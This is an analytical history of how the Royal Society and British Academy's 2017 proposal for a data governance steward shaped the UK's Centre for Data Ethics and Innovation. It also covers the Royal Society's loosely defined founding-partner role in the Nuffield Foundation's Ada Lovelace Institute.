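# The Royal Society's part in founding the Ada Lovelace Institute and UK data-ethics bodies

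## The 2017 proposal for a body to oversee data governance

The Royal Society is the UK's national academy of sciences, and the British Academy is its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. In June 2017 the two academies jointly called for a new independent organisation to oversee how the country governs data. The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body, in November 2017. In 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute on data and AI, with the Royal Society among its partners. The academies had proposed something more unusual than a data ethics body, so how far either organisation came from their proposal depends on its details.

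Data governance means the laws, regulators, standards and practices that determine how organisations may collect, manage and use data. No single office is in charge of it. In a 2018 response to a government consultation, the British Academy and Royal Society said that those who govern data include the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law across all sectors; the National Data Guardian, who focuses on medical data; the UK Statistics Authority; research funders; universities; judges; industry bodies; and professional societies.

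### Earlier calls for a data ethics council

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, had asked for a new body before the academies did. Its executive director, Hetan Shah, later recalled in the society's *Two data ethics bodies announce board members and remit* that it had wanted a national Council for Data Ethics since 2015. In evidence for *The big data dilemma* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, he pointed out that the United States had a council on the ethics of big data and wondered whether the UK needed one. He hoped that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, would take the lead.

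The committee agreed with him. It thought public distrust over privacy and security was often well founded. A recent example was care.data, a stalled NHS programme to combine patients' records. In February 2016 the committee recommended that the government set up a Council of Data Ethics within the Turing Institute to address the legal and ethical problems of weighing privacy and security against public benefit.

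In its reply, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published on 26 April 2016, the government agreed with the idea of independent oversight and said it would "consider how" to establish a Council for Data Science Ethics. It called the Turing Institute "well placed" to play a leading role, but gave no date, budget or membership for the council. Robertson (2016), in *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*, described a firmer commitment, reporting that ministers had accepted the recommendation and that the council was expected to sit in the Turing Institute. The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, said she was pleased.

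The council was never set up in that form. In October 2016 the committee repeated its call in a report on robotics and AI, and also asked for a standing Commission on AI at the Turing Institute. The academies had already begun their own review, and the Royal Society (2016) said the same day that it hoped this review would help the government arrange the governance of AI and data. According to the committee's report on algorithms, published by the UK Parliament in May 2018, the government replied in January 2017 that the academies were already working on this.

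Also in January 2017, the Turing Institute announced a Data Ethics Group, which was separate from the promised council. *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017) described six academics, including Floridi as chair, who would steer the Institute's own research on data ethics and advise colleagues on good practice. Apart from some public events, this work would be internal. Three months later, the Royal Statistical Society was still asking MPs for a national independent council in its *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017).

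When the academies reported in June 2017, the government had already agreed in principle to some kind of independent body. It had done so fourteen months earlier, but had then pointed to the academies' review instead of creating one.

### The academies' review

The review opened with a seminar on 26 July 2016 and a request for written evidence that September. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data Governance Call for Evidence* defined governance broadly, as "the social, ethical and legal consideration of the uses of data", whether through formal organisations, public engagement or unwritten understandings. The academies also set out to propose a "sustained and flexible platform" for debating data governance and spreading good practice. Some kind of standing forum was therefore likely before any evidence came in, though its form was still undecided.

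Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson co-chaired the work. Leyser, a plant biologist, led the Royal Society's science policy advisory group, and Richardson, a legal scholar, was the British Academy's vice president for public policy. Their working group included Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, a trade association of more than 900 technology companies.

Eighteen organisations and individuals sent evidence, with health and medical research heavily represented. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence* includes one case that strongly supports the academies' point. Ruth Gilbert, of the Administrative Data Research Centre for England, described an attempt to link hospital records with school results to study how children with chronic illnesses fare in education. Her centre had been working on this since November 2013 with NHS Digital, which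 held the hospital data. When she wrote in January 2017, the Department for Education had approved the project more than a year earlier, but NHS Digital still had not. The Academy of Medical Sciences complained that even within health, many bodies issued guidance on data but none had the authority to settle a question.

techUK was much less worried. It told the academies that it knew of no evidence of concern about how well current frameworks worked, and it opposed new legislation. Part of the disagreement was over words, since techUK took data governance to mean keeping data available, accurate, confidential and secure inside an organisation. A company can do all of that perfectly and still put the data to a use that people object to. techUK did support a Council of Data Ethics, independent of government once established, but it asked whether the country needed one new body or several, and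 it did not want any of them to duplicate the ICO.

### What the academies proposed

*Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) set out the conclusions in 95 pages. According to the Royal Society's press release of 29 June, *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), existing arrangements provided much of what the country needed but left clear gaps and too many silos. A Royal Society blog post of the same day, also titled *Data management and use* (2017), described a "patchwork" in which each sector had worked out its own rules as technologies arrived, with too little thought for what happens when someone connects data across sectors.

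The academies recommended a set of principles and a body to look after them. The overarching principle was the promotion of human flourishing, by which they meant that data should serve individuals and communities. Under it came four practical principles. Systems of data governance should protect individual and collective rights and interests; make trade-offs transparently, accountably and inclusively; seek out good practices and learn from success and failure; and enhance existing democratic governance. These principles are hard to disagree with, but they are too general to settle particular cases. A hospital could use them to guide how it decides whether to share scans with a software company, but it would still have to weigh the decision itself. The academies therefore also wanted a body whose job was partly to get the principles into use.

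The academies called it a stewardship body, and they described its work by sorting everything that data governance has to do into three groups of functions:

- **Anticipate, monitor and evaluate.** Think through alternative futures, manage risks, keep pace with change and reflect on performance.
- **Build practices and set standards.** Develop sound ways of working and spread them quickly to the sectors that could use them.
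- **Clarify, enforce and remedy.** Make sure there are adequate arrangements for gathering evidence, debating and deciding, and for acting on the decision through permissions, incentives, penalties and remedies for harm.

The steward's task was to ensure that someone carried out these functions, not to carry them all out itself. The British Academy and Royal Society explained in 2018 that such a body should mainly recommend action to others, including how to fill a gap where nobody performs a function, and should act itself only where no one else could. The Royal Society's press release had made this less clear by listing the functions as things the body would do, although it softened "enforce and remedy" to proposing solutions where tensions arise.

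The academies also required six characteristics:

- independence from industry, civil society, academia and government, so that people would trust it on controversial questions;
- deep connections to diverse communities, with dialogue between the public and all of those groups;
- expertise across and beyond the academic disciplines, practitioners' knowledge included;
- tight coupling to decision processes, so that decision-makers would refer to it formally or informally;
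- durability and visibility, with a lifetime long enough to earn lasting confidence;
- a national focus with global relevance, learning from other countries and influencing them.

A body that ministers and companies consult every week will find it hard to stay independent, because it will tend to adopt their views. If it keeps its distance, though, they may not consult it at all. The academies expected openness to resolve most of this conflict, which seems optimistic for an organisation with no formal powers.

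The steward would have overseen the whole system of regulators and rules, but without the power to enforce rules on organisations, as the ICO does with data-protection law. The academies later argued that a regulatory role might put organisations off talking to it. The steward would also have examined whether the right ethics committees existed and whether they learned from one another, rather than judging particular proposals itself. The UK Statistics Authority already had one such committee, the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, which advised on proposed uses of data for statistics and research.

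"Stewardship" can also mean looking after a particular collection of data for other people, a sense that has since become common. The usual example is a *data trust*, an organisation that holds or manages data under agreed terms for those with a stake in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) is about this kind of stewardship. So is *Fostering trustworthy data sharing*, which discusses organisations that steward data "on behalf of others" and cites the academies' body in the same passage. Unlike a data trust, which has to protect a dataset and answer to people for it, the academies' steward would have held no data.

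Bond (2017), in *Data Management and Use*, a note for the law firm Bristows, observed within days that the academies had made no specific recommendation about the body's location, funding or status. Those gaps matter because the body has to be both independent and durable, and whoever pays for it can usually close it. The Commons committee wrote in its 2018 report on algorithms that the academies had rehearsed important principles around data protection but had not tackled algorithms more generally. This criticism has some merit, since the academies had built their proposal around the management and use of data, while Walker's endorsement in the Royal Society's press release was all about intelligent machines and keeping control of them.

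### The case for a steward

Hardly anyone disputed the academies' starting premise that data no longer stays in the sector that produced it. Gilbert's hospital and school records are one example. Guy Cohen of Privitar, a privacy-technology company, gave another in a paper for a seminar that the academies held on 16 October 2017. With enough data about individuals, he wrote, insurers could price each person's risk so finely that some people would become uninsurable.

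The academies then claimed that governance had not adapted to this movement of data. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, the published record of that seminar, gives the example of a service that keeps its promise not to share customers' personal data, but works out their preferences from the data and sells those conclusions to another company. The customer falls into a gap between data protection and consumer protection. Anonymised data falls into a similar gap, because data-protection rules stop applying once nobody can identify the people concerned.

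Another premise was that the concepts people use to settle such questions, especially consent, ownership and privacy, are under strain. Consent is the clearest case. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had told the Commons committee's big data inquiry that consent given when data is collected cannot protect all of people's interests if they cannot foresee how others will link or reuse the data. City authorities face the same problem when they use wifi signals to study passengers' journeys, and the security services cannot ask a suspect's permission.

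The academies therefore concluded that somebody must oversee data governance as a whole. That seems right, because if harms arise in the gaps between regulators, no single regulator has much reason to look for them. It is less clear that the job needed a new organisation. The government could have widened the ICO's remit or obliged regulators to work together. The ICO already covered every sector and was about to gain stronger powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, due in May 2018, so techUK wanted any discussion to begin there. The best reply is that the ICO's remit centres on personal data and existing law, and the academies wanted someone to look beyond both. This supports giving someone the job more strongly than it supports creating an independent body to do it.

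The academies used fertility treatment as a precedent. After the birth of the first test-tube baby, an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock examined the ethics of the new techniques and recommended what became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The British Academy's *Data Governance* page credits the authority with "independent, authoritative and trusted advice", and speakers at the October seminar praised it for steering a debate that could have ended in a backlash. The example is fair evidence that early action can work, but it is a poor model for the steward because the HFEA is a regulator. It licenses and inspects clinics, which is partly why its advice carries weight. It also deals with a limited number of clinics whose activities are easy to recognise. The academies conceded that data was "potentially more complicated", since its collection and use affect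 everyone daily and people's views change with the purpose.

### Objections and advice from the October 2017 seminar

The October seminar was about what a steward should do first, and fourteen short papers accompanied it. In one of them, Simon Burall of Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, warned against letting the new body do the country's public engagement. Attitudes to data differ between health, education and defence, and they shift over time, so the organisations that hold the data need to understand those attitudes at first hand. Burall argued that they would not learn to engage the public if a central body did it for them. He wanted the steward to help other organisations engage, piece together what they heard, and cajole those that were reluctant.

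Michelle Brook and Anthony Zacharzewski of the Democratic Society, which works on public participation, worried that the proposed body would talk only to experts. They expected a strong temptation to have good conversations with academics, charities and start-ups, and said giving in to it would be "a serious mistake". They did not think a few lay members would help, because lay members gain expertise, start to side with one party or another, and stop being a check. They preferred open meetings, streamed where possible, and quick, cheap ways of hearing from a representative range of people, with citizens' juries for the occasional big question.

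These two pieces of advice are only just compatible. A steward could consult citizens about its own decisions and leave hospitals and councils to consult the people they serve, but doing both well takes money and staff, and the academies had not said where these would come from.

Among the other participants, Cohen asked for a framework for big data analytics with tests for fairness, and for a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies. Some speakers wanted better access to data for small companies, and some wanted a body that would tell positive stories about data to win public confidence. That last request conflicts with the rest, because an organisation that promotes data use will struggle to be seen as a neutral judge of it. The variety of requests could be a sign of real need, but it also suggests that "stewardship" was broad enough for each person to read their own preferred institution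 into it.

Estelle Clark of the Chartered Quality Institute, the professional body for quality management, came closest to addressing the practical work of setting up the proposed body. She proposed that each function should go to the most peripheral part of the body that could reasonably perform it. She also wanted a board and a long-term budget in place within six months, and thought the body was arguably already overdue. The government announced a centre of its own in the Budget of 22 November 2017, five weeks after the seminar.

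## How the proposal fed into the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Conservative Party promised a data ethics body in its manifesto for the 2017 general election, launched on 18 May, six weeks before the academies published their report. On page 79, the party proposed a "Data Use and Ethics Commission", a group of experts who would tell regulators and Parliament how organisations were using data and how to stop them abusing it. The medical-privacy campaign medConfidential quoted the pledge in *A first look at the Manifestos*. Engadget's *What the Conservative election manifesto means for UK tech* (2017) singled out the party's plan for a "digital charter", a framework of rules for how people and companies behave online.

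The published report therefore cannot have prompted the original commitment. But the manifesto's single sentence left almost everything about the new body undecided, and the academies said a good deal about what such a body should be like.

### From the manifesto to a founding board

On 29 June 2017, the day the academies' report came out, the digital minister Matt Hancock agreed on BBC radio that data technologies needed "strong governance". According to Research Professional News, he backed a body that would advise the government on ethical issues. This was already narrower than the academies' proposal for an independent steward that would make recommendations to anyone involved in governing data.

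On 10 July a Conservative peer, Baroness Harding, asked when the promised commission would be set up. Lord Ashton, a junior minister in the digital department, replied that he could be more specific about timing once the government had considered various reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report" (Hansard, 2017). He added that ministers had not yet specified the commission's structure, function and remit.

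That autumn ministers rejected the alternative of expanding the Information Commissioner's role instead of creating a new body. Lord Stevenson, for the opposition, proposed a code of practice on data ethics and wanted the Commissioner to fine organisations that broke it. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *Lords propose a data ethics code of practice* that Lord Ashton refused, saying the Commissioner's job was to advise on applying data-protection law and that she was "not a moral philosopher". He repeated that the government would set up an expert advisory body.

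The Chancellor announced CDEI in the Budget of 22 November. The Budget, as quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, described a "world-first advisory body" that would work with government, regulators and industry "to lay the foundations for AI adoption". The commission proposed in the May manifesto was to advise Parliament and help prevent the abuse of data. The Budget shifted the emphasis to helping people and companies take up AI, and no longer included Parliament among the bodies the centre would work with.

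In June 2018 Hancock, by then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, opened a twelve-week consultation on how CDEI should operate. His department, DCMS, set out its plans in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). On 18 June the Royal Society (2018) welcomed the appointment of Roger Taylor as chair. Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a health-data company, and chaired the exams regulator Ofqual.

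The government replied to the consultation on 20 November 2018, in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), and named the board at the same time. The UK government's announcement, *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, put the fertility expert Robert Winston at the top. The board also included Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage. Computer Weekly's *Jeremy Wright announces Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board* reported that members would serve for two years from 26 November. Two of them, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, had sat on the House of Lords committee on AI. Their colleague Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the appointments and the clearer account of CDEI's role on 21 November, according to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

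### How much credit the report deserves

The academies and their allies were fairly careful about claiming credit. Leyser (2017) gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee the day before the Budget and wrote to its chair a week later that the new centre "reflects our recommendations". The Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018) used the same verb in January, after Theresa May described the plans at Davos. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) went a little further, claiming that the academies' recommendation had "in part led to" the announcement. "In part" seems about right, although the Foundation was not neutral, since it had supported that recommendation.

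The best documentary evidence is in the consultation paper. In paragraph 1.8, DCMS wrote that the Centre followed the Chancellor's promise of funding and had grown out of the manifesto commitment and other organisations' proposals. A footnote gives three examples of those proposals. One is pages 58 to 81 of the academies' report, about a quarter of its length. The others are one page each from the Commons committee's report on big data and a 2016 Royal Statistical Society paper. An annex lists fourteen reports and initiatives that DCMS credited with providing "an important foundation for the design of the Centre". They include the academies' report and a separate Royal Society report on machine learning.

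This shows that officials knew the report and were willing to say they had used it. It is weaker evidence that the report changed what they did, because governments like to cite respected bodies that agree with them. Several other organisations on the list could also claim some influence. The innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a "machine intelligence commission" in February 2016. The idea that CDEI should work on data trusts came from Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's October 2017 review of the AI industry for the government. Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is not on the list, told CSER that his centre had long supported such a body.

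Better evidence of the academies' influence is that CDEI's planned role was recognisably that of the steward proposed in their report, with features that the earlier proposals lacked. The Commons committee had wanted a council inside the Alan Turing Institute, and the commission proposed in the manifesto was to give expert advice. Neither proposal covered oversight of the whole system of data governance. In June 2018, however, DCMS wanted CDEI to look for gaps across the "governance landscape", share good practice between sectors, leave regulation to the existing regulators, and publish an assessment of the whole landscape once a parliament.

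Leyser argued in her letter that governance should focus on the uses of data-driven technologies, "not the technologies themselves". Seven months later DCMS wrote that it was often the applications of these technologies, "not the technologies themselves", that required governance. The idea is common, so the similar wording is weak evidence of influence by itself, but it is consistent with Lord Ashton's promise to consider the academies' report before deciding the body's form.

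There is much less evidence that the review had influence before it was published. The Royal Society and British Academy's *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses* (2016) lists government representatives among those at the project's opening seminar. The Royal Society (2017) reported that in January 2017 the review's co-chairs welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" and hoped that their recommendations would inform whatever came next. Ministers therefore knew that a report was coming, and whoever drafted the manifesto may have known too. But none of this shows that the review is why the manifesto included the commission. A simpler explanation is that the government had already agreed in principle to a data ethics council in April 2016. If anything, the review's clearest effect before June 2017 was to give the government a reason to wait.

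Without the academies' report, the UK would probably still have had some sort of data ethics body by the end of 2018, but that body would have been less likely to have a remit covering all of data governance.

### Matching the functions

DCMS gave CDEI three functions, which line up with the academies' three groups.

| The academies' group | CDEI's function | What CDEI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate, monitor and evaluate | Analyse and anticipate | Commission research, review regulation for gaps, look out for new technologies |
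| Build practices and set standards | Agree and articulate best practice | Work on standards and codes of conduct, assess ways of sharing data |
| Clarify, enforce and remedy | Advise on the need for action | Recommend policy and legislation to government, advise regulators |

The British Academy and Royal Society said in their joint response to the consultation that CDEI's functions "mirror" those they had proposed. That is fair for the first two rows. The third matches less closely because the academies had included penalties and remedies for harm. For example, if an automated system wrongly rejected someone's job application, the academies wanted the steward to make sure that the applicant could seek redress. CDEI might have reached the same question through its review of gaps in regulation, but its terms of reference do not mention remedies.

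The two lists also differ in scope, since the academies' groups covered the work of the whole system, whereas DCMS listed CDEI's own tasks, which the academies thought too large for it to manage alone. DCMS wanted "well defined, concrete projects", and the government used the 2018 Budget to commission the first two, one on how companies use data to shape people's experience online and the other on bias in decisions made with algorithms. Both subjects cut across sectors, so a steward might well have chosen them. But a small organisation with reports to deliver has less time to watch everyone else, and respondents to the consultation had already remarked on CDEI's modest budget.

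### Independence and the other characteristics

CDEI lacked independence, the first of the six characteristics that the academies had required of a steward. DCMS sponsored the Centre and staffed it with the department's own civil servants, and CDEI was formally an advisory committee of the department. The chair was accountable to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance and had to agree its annual work programme with the minister. These terms were slightly tighter than those DCMS had proposed in June, under which the chair would set the Centre's direction "in dialogue with" the minister.

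Some safeguards would have made it awkward for a minister to suppress or rewrite a finding. The terms of reference required impartial advice, DCMS promised to publish CDEI's reports, and the board included people with reputations to protect. These safeguards did much less to protect the choice of subject. For example, a minister who did not want CDEI to examine a particular government database could decline to agree a work programme that included it.

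Leyser had hoped that Parliament would play a "robust role" in scrutinising the Centre, and many respondents asked for CDEI to report to it. The draft terms of June 2018 included a duty to report regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. DCMS dropped that duty from the final terms. Instead, CDEI would send an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. DCMS said this strengthened its original proposals, and an annual report is at least a definite commitment. But it meant that CDEI's reporting to Parliament would go through the minister, whom Parliament was best placed to hold to account.

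CDEI did better on most of the other characteristics. It had an explicit mandate to advise the government, which promised to answer its substantive recommendations within six months. CDEI was thus closely tied to decisions, though this was partly a result of its dependence on the government. DCMS had sought board members with expertise in data science, ethics, law, economics, regulation and public communication, as well as "moral or religious thinkers", which covers most of what the academies meant by expertise beyond the academic disciplines. The terms also gave CDEI a part in international debates about standards and agreements.

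The other serious gap was durability, because CDEI was an interim body that the government could close without asking Parliament. DCMS promised to put it on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it and set out its duties, and a minister alone could not close it or change those duties.

### What respondents asked for

More than a hundred organisations and individuals replied to the consultation. The academies were among the most supportive, calling the proposed role and objectives "eminently sensible". They did not object to DCMS's sponsorship or to the chair's accountability to the minister, both of which were in the consultation paper, although these arrangements are hard to reconcile with what the academies had written a year earlier. They looked instead to a board with broad expertise to keep CDEI independent, and perhaps expected legislation to deal with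 the rest.

Their main request was for more public dialogue. They wanted it placed higher among CDEI's objectives, and they wanted the Centre to find out what people know and think, with help from organisations that already had the skills. They also wanted members of the public and other bodies to have a clear way to raise issues themselves, and they warned DCMS not to underestimate the cost.

DCMS agreed that CDEI had a "critical role" in public debate but ruled out large education campaigns, which it thought others could run better. The draft terms of reference had listed the public alongside industry and regulators as groups with which CDEI would hold "consultation and dialogue". The final version gave citizens and consumers a separate line, but the purpose was now "to understand the range of societal attitudes", which a survey can do without any discussion. The academies therefore got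 more prominence for the public but, on paper, somewhat less dialogue.

Other respondents worried about adding to a crowded field. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre* described an "increasingly crowded data landscape", although the RSS had long campaigned for a new body. In the ICO's *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), Elizabeth Denham noted that she already had a legal duty to advise the government on protecting personal data. She wanted CDEI to fill gaps and help existing bodies work together. But she accepted that there were gaps, such as the use of fully anonymised data that still has a significant effect on individuals. This is useful support for the academies' argument because it comes from the regulator whose remit might otherwise have been extended.

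DCMS responded by asking CDEI to publish a strategy by spring 2019 explaining how it would work with other organisations, including two that the government was setting up at the same time, the AI Council and the Office for AI. The worry about overlap was reasonable. In June DCMS had said that CDEI would play a key role in overseeing new frameworks for sharing data, but the November announcement of CDEI's board also included plans for the Office for AI to develop data trusts with the Open Data Institute.

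There was also disagreement about putting ethics and innovation in one organisation. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics. Some charities and academics doubted that CDEI could challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. The academies supported combining the two aims but said they sometimes conflict. They also asked for more attention to the opportunities that data offers, since most of DCMS's proposed themes were about problems.

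DCMS replied that ethics and innovation were "mutually supporting", because clear ethical rules build public trust and trust helps new products to spread. This works when customers can see what a company is doing, but much less well when the company quietly sells conclusions about their preferences, because people cannot withdraw their trust over something they never hear about. DCMS accepted that CDEI should be mindful of conflicts of interest, particularly over data sharing. It expected CDEI to resolve them by bringing the different sides together, but did not say whether ethics or innovation should take priority if that failed.

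The academies supported putting CDEI on a statutory footing without giving it regulatory powers. If experience showed that regulators were ignoring CDEI, they were open to a law that could oblige regulators to consult it and take account of its recommendations. They took the idea from the Digital Economy Act 2017, which they said required bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before changing how they collect data. Denham was more cautious about powers. She was concerned that letting CDEI demand information from organisations might conflict with her own powers and affect her investigations.

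The academies proposed a body with no powers, which would depend on the goodwill of ministers even if an Act protected its existence. Ministers could ignore its advice or cut its budget, and those who wanted it might move on. Jeremy Wright had already replaced Hancock as Secretary of State by the time the government responded to the consultation. A duty to consult would have helped with regulators, but the academies did not propose one for ministers, and the six-month deadline for government replies was only an undertaking. Still, regulatory powers would have duplicated the ICO's and might have made organisations wary of talking to CDEI, so the academies' compromise was probably the best one available, though it relied on there being an Act.

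The academies thought the mere prospect of legislation would affect how others treated CDEI from the start. In June 2018 DCMS had said it would seek a statutory footing for it "as soon as possible". By November DCMS was still committed to this, but only after an initial phase of work and "subject to securing the necessary approvals and legislative space".

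## The Royal Society as a founding partner of the Ada Lovelace Institute

While ministers were deciding what CDEI should be, the Nuffield Foundation was planning a second body outside government. The foundation first called it the Convention, an independent group on data and AI ethics. By March 2018 the plan had become the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The Royal Society was involved from early on. On 10 July 2017, eleven days after the academies published their report, Lord Ashton told the Lords that Nuffield would develop plans for a convention with both academies, the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Statistical Society. He said the government supported the idea and would contribute to it (Parallel Parliament, *Data Ethics Commission*, 2017). Nuffield and the academies had probably been talking before the report came out, since eleven days is very little time to think up an institution and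 find four partners.

### The Convention

By November the Nuffield Foundation was also working with techUK, the Wellcome Trust (which funds medical research) and the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organisation founded by the creator of eBay). In its response to that month's Budget, Nuffield described the Convention as a space "upstream of government and regulation", where people with different interests could anticipate problems with new uses of data.

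Nuffield's chief executive, Tim Gardam, gave a fuller account at a techUK conference in December, in *Social well-being and data ethics* (Gardam, 2017). He described three spheres. The ICO handled regulation. CDEI should provide the wider oversight that the academies had called stewardship. The Convention would work in the third sphere, independently of government and with more room for foresight. Nuffield thus assigned the academies' central idea to the government's body rather than its own. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2017* (2018) repeated this division, with CDEI providing "stewardship".

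The Convention was to concentrate on lawful uses of data that could still do widespread harm or good, unsettle norms such as consent and privacy, or have unforeseeable consequences. Gardam seems to have had in mind cases such as insurance pricing that leaves some people uninsurable but may break no law. He envisaged a chair, 12 to 15 members and around ten staff. Members would commission studies from working parties, which they would lead and which would include outsiders.

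The model was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the Foundation had set up in 1991 to examine ethical questions in biology and medicine. Participants in the academies' October 2017 seminar had already suggested this model, according to the Royal Society's published record. Gardam quoted the hope, recorded in the minute that led to the Council, of anticipating new techniques instead of waiting for "public disquiet and anxiety". He argued that the Council owed its influence to its independence and lack of formal powers.

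He also admitted that the comparison had limits. New medical techniques mostly come from universities and research companies that already have ethics procedures, and they take years to reach patients, whereas a software company can release an idea to the public almost at once. The academies' comparison with the fertility regulator had the same weakness. It is serious in both cases because a committee that deliberates for eighteen months is much more useful when the technology takes ten years to arrive.

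The Convention's most direct borrowing from the academies was its underlying aim, human flourishing. Gardam credited their report with "much of the initial thinking in this space". He had heard that the phrase "human flourishing" troubled government lawyers because it was hard to put into legislation, and he thought this was a good reason for the Convention to keep it.

### The announcement of March 2018

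The Nuffield Foundation announced the institute on 27 March 2018, according to an account published the next day (techUK, 2018). It committed £5 million over five years, the first spending from a new £20 million fund for large projects. It named the institute after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace and gave it three aims: to bring together diverse voices on the ethics of data and AI, to build evidence on how these technologies affect different groups in society, and to promote practices that deserve public trust. The stated aims no longer included human flourishing, though Nuffield's annual report for 2017 still used the phrase.

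The eight partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the Wellcome Trust, techUK, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Omidyar Network's governance arm, later called Luminate.

Nuffield traced the momentum behind the institute to the Royal Statistical Society's data manifesto, the Commons committee's 2016 report on big data and, "most recently", the academies' report. It also pointed to that month's news reports of Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data and the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, said the public often got to scrutinise such technologies only after something had gone wrong.

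Julie Maxton, the Royal Society's executive director, linked the institute to the 2017 report. She said that the current framework for governing data could not keep pace with technology, and that the academies had highlighted the need for careful stewardship. She added that the institute "can play an important part in making that happen". She presented the institute as a contributor to stewardship, but did not say that Nuffield had created the body the academies had asked for.

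### What "founding partner" meant

Sources use different terms for the Royal Society and the institute's other partners. Nuffield called them "contributing partners" in March 2018. In September the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) called them "founding partners" in its response to the government's consultation on CDEI. The British Academy and Royal Society called themselves "partners" in their own response. The institute later wrote, on a page headed *Our funders*, that Nuffield established it "in collaboration with" them. None of these documents defines the term it uses.

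Being a founding partner gave the Royal Society no legal status in the institute, because the institute was not a separate legal body. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2018* (2019) explains that the Foundation houses several "semi-autonomous bodies", which are legally part of it but have their own governing structures. The institute was one of them. The Royal Society therefore had no company or charity to co-own, and Nuffield's seven trustees kept overall responsibility.

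There is no sign that the Royal Society contributed money. Nuffield records contributions from partners in its accounts. In 2018 it recorded £740,000 in grants for the Council on Bioethics and £170,000 for a student placement scheme, but nothing for the institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate as additional funders. Luminate was a partner that became a funder, but the Royal Society is not on the list.

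The Royal Society's *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2018) puts spending on the data governance report "and related activities" at £0.1 million for the year to March 2018. That figure might include staff time spent on the Convention, which would be a real contribution, but the Society gave no breakdown in its financial review.

The Society's clearest contribution was the report it had co-written, which gave the Convention its aim and much of its starting analysis. It also helped bring people together, though less than Nuffield did. At the academies' October seminar, people from health, city government, business and national security discussed priorities for data governance, and the published record described a gap in foresight that the Convention might fill. Nuffield brought the partners together and had a Data Ethics Advisory Board. One board member, techUK's Antony Walker, had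 also been in the academies' working group, so at least one person brought knowledge of the earlier discussions to the new project. It is unclear who, if anyone, represented the Royal Society on the board.

Finally, the Society gave its endorsement. In November 2017, before Maxton's statement, Leyser told the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Society supported the Convention. An endorsement from the national academy of sciences can help a new institute persuade ministers and companies to engage with it.

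The Society said little about the institute in its annual reviews, however. Its list of achievements for the year to March 2018 mentioned the academies' call for a steward and then the government's £9 million commitment to CDEI, but not the institute. Nuffield had announced the institute only days before the year ended, so the omission may mean little. But Maxton's review of the following year, in the Royal Society's *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2019), described a series of public events on AI and data governance and again did not mention the institute. The Society seems to have regarded the institute as Nuffield's project, which it had helped and was happy to support.

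This is probably all that Nuffield wanted. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, a speech to the British Computer Society, Gardam (2019) invited the society to become a partner too and asked it to bring "its intellectual capital". The Council on Bioethics is an example of a more binding partnership. Wellcome and the Medical Research Council had funded the Council jointly with Nuffield since 1994, and in 2017 the three funders set up a governing board and appointed its chair. Nuffield copied the Council's method of deliberation for the institute, but not its shared funding and control.

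### The first board

Gardam had said in 2017 that members of the Convention would sit "in their own right as individuals", not as holders of official positions. Nuffield kept to this. It made Alan Wilson executive chair in September 2018, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace Institute gets board to drive AI research for social good* (2018). Wilson oversaw an open recruitment process, and Nuffield then appointed four members, whom it introduced in the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*:

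- Alix Dunn, a social entrepreneur who advised organisations on technology;
- Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who also ran the Turing Institute's public policy programme;
- Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk;
- Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society.

Nuffield added a fifth, Azeem Azhar, soon afterwards.

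Several of these people had close ties to partners. Wilson had been the Turing Institute's chief executive when Nuffield announced the partnership, Margetts worked there, and Shah ran the Royal Statistical Society. None of the published biographies mentions a post at the Royal Society. Nuffield did not describe any seat as belonging to a partner, so it appears that Shah held his personally and the Royal Statistical Society could not have passed it to his successor.

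The same distinction applies to fellowships. Price was a Fellow of the British Academy, but that did not make him its delegate. The Royal Society had 1,462 Fellows in March 2018, whom existing Fellows had elected for excellence in science. Any of them could have joined the institute's board and brought useful knowledge and contacts. But unless the Society had nominated them, they would not speak for it, and it could not recall or replace them if it disliked what the institute did. The number of Fellows on the board would therefore be a poor measure of the Society's influence.

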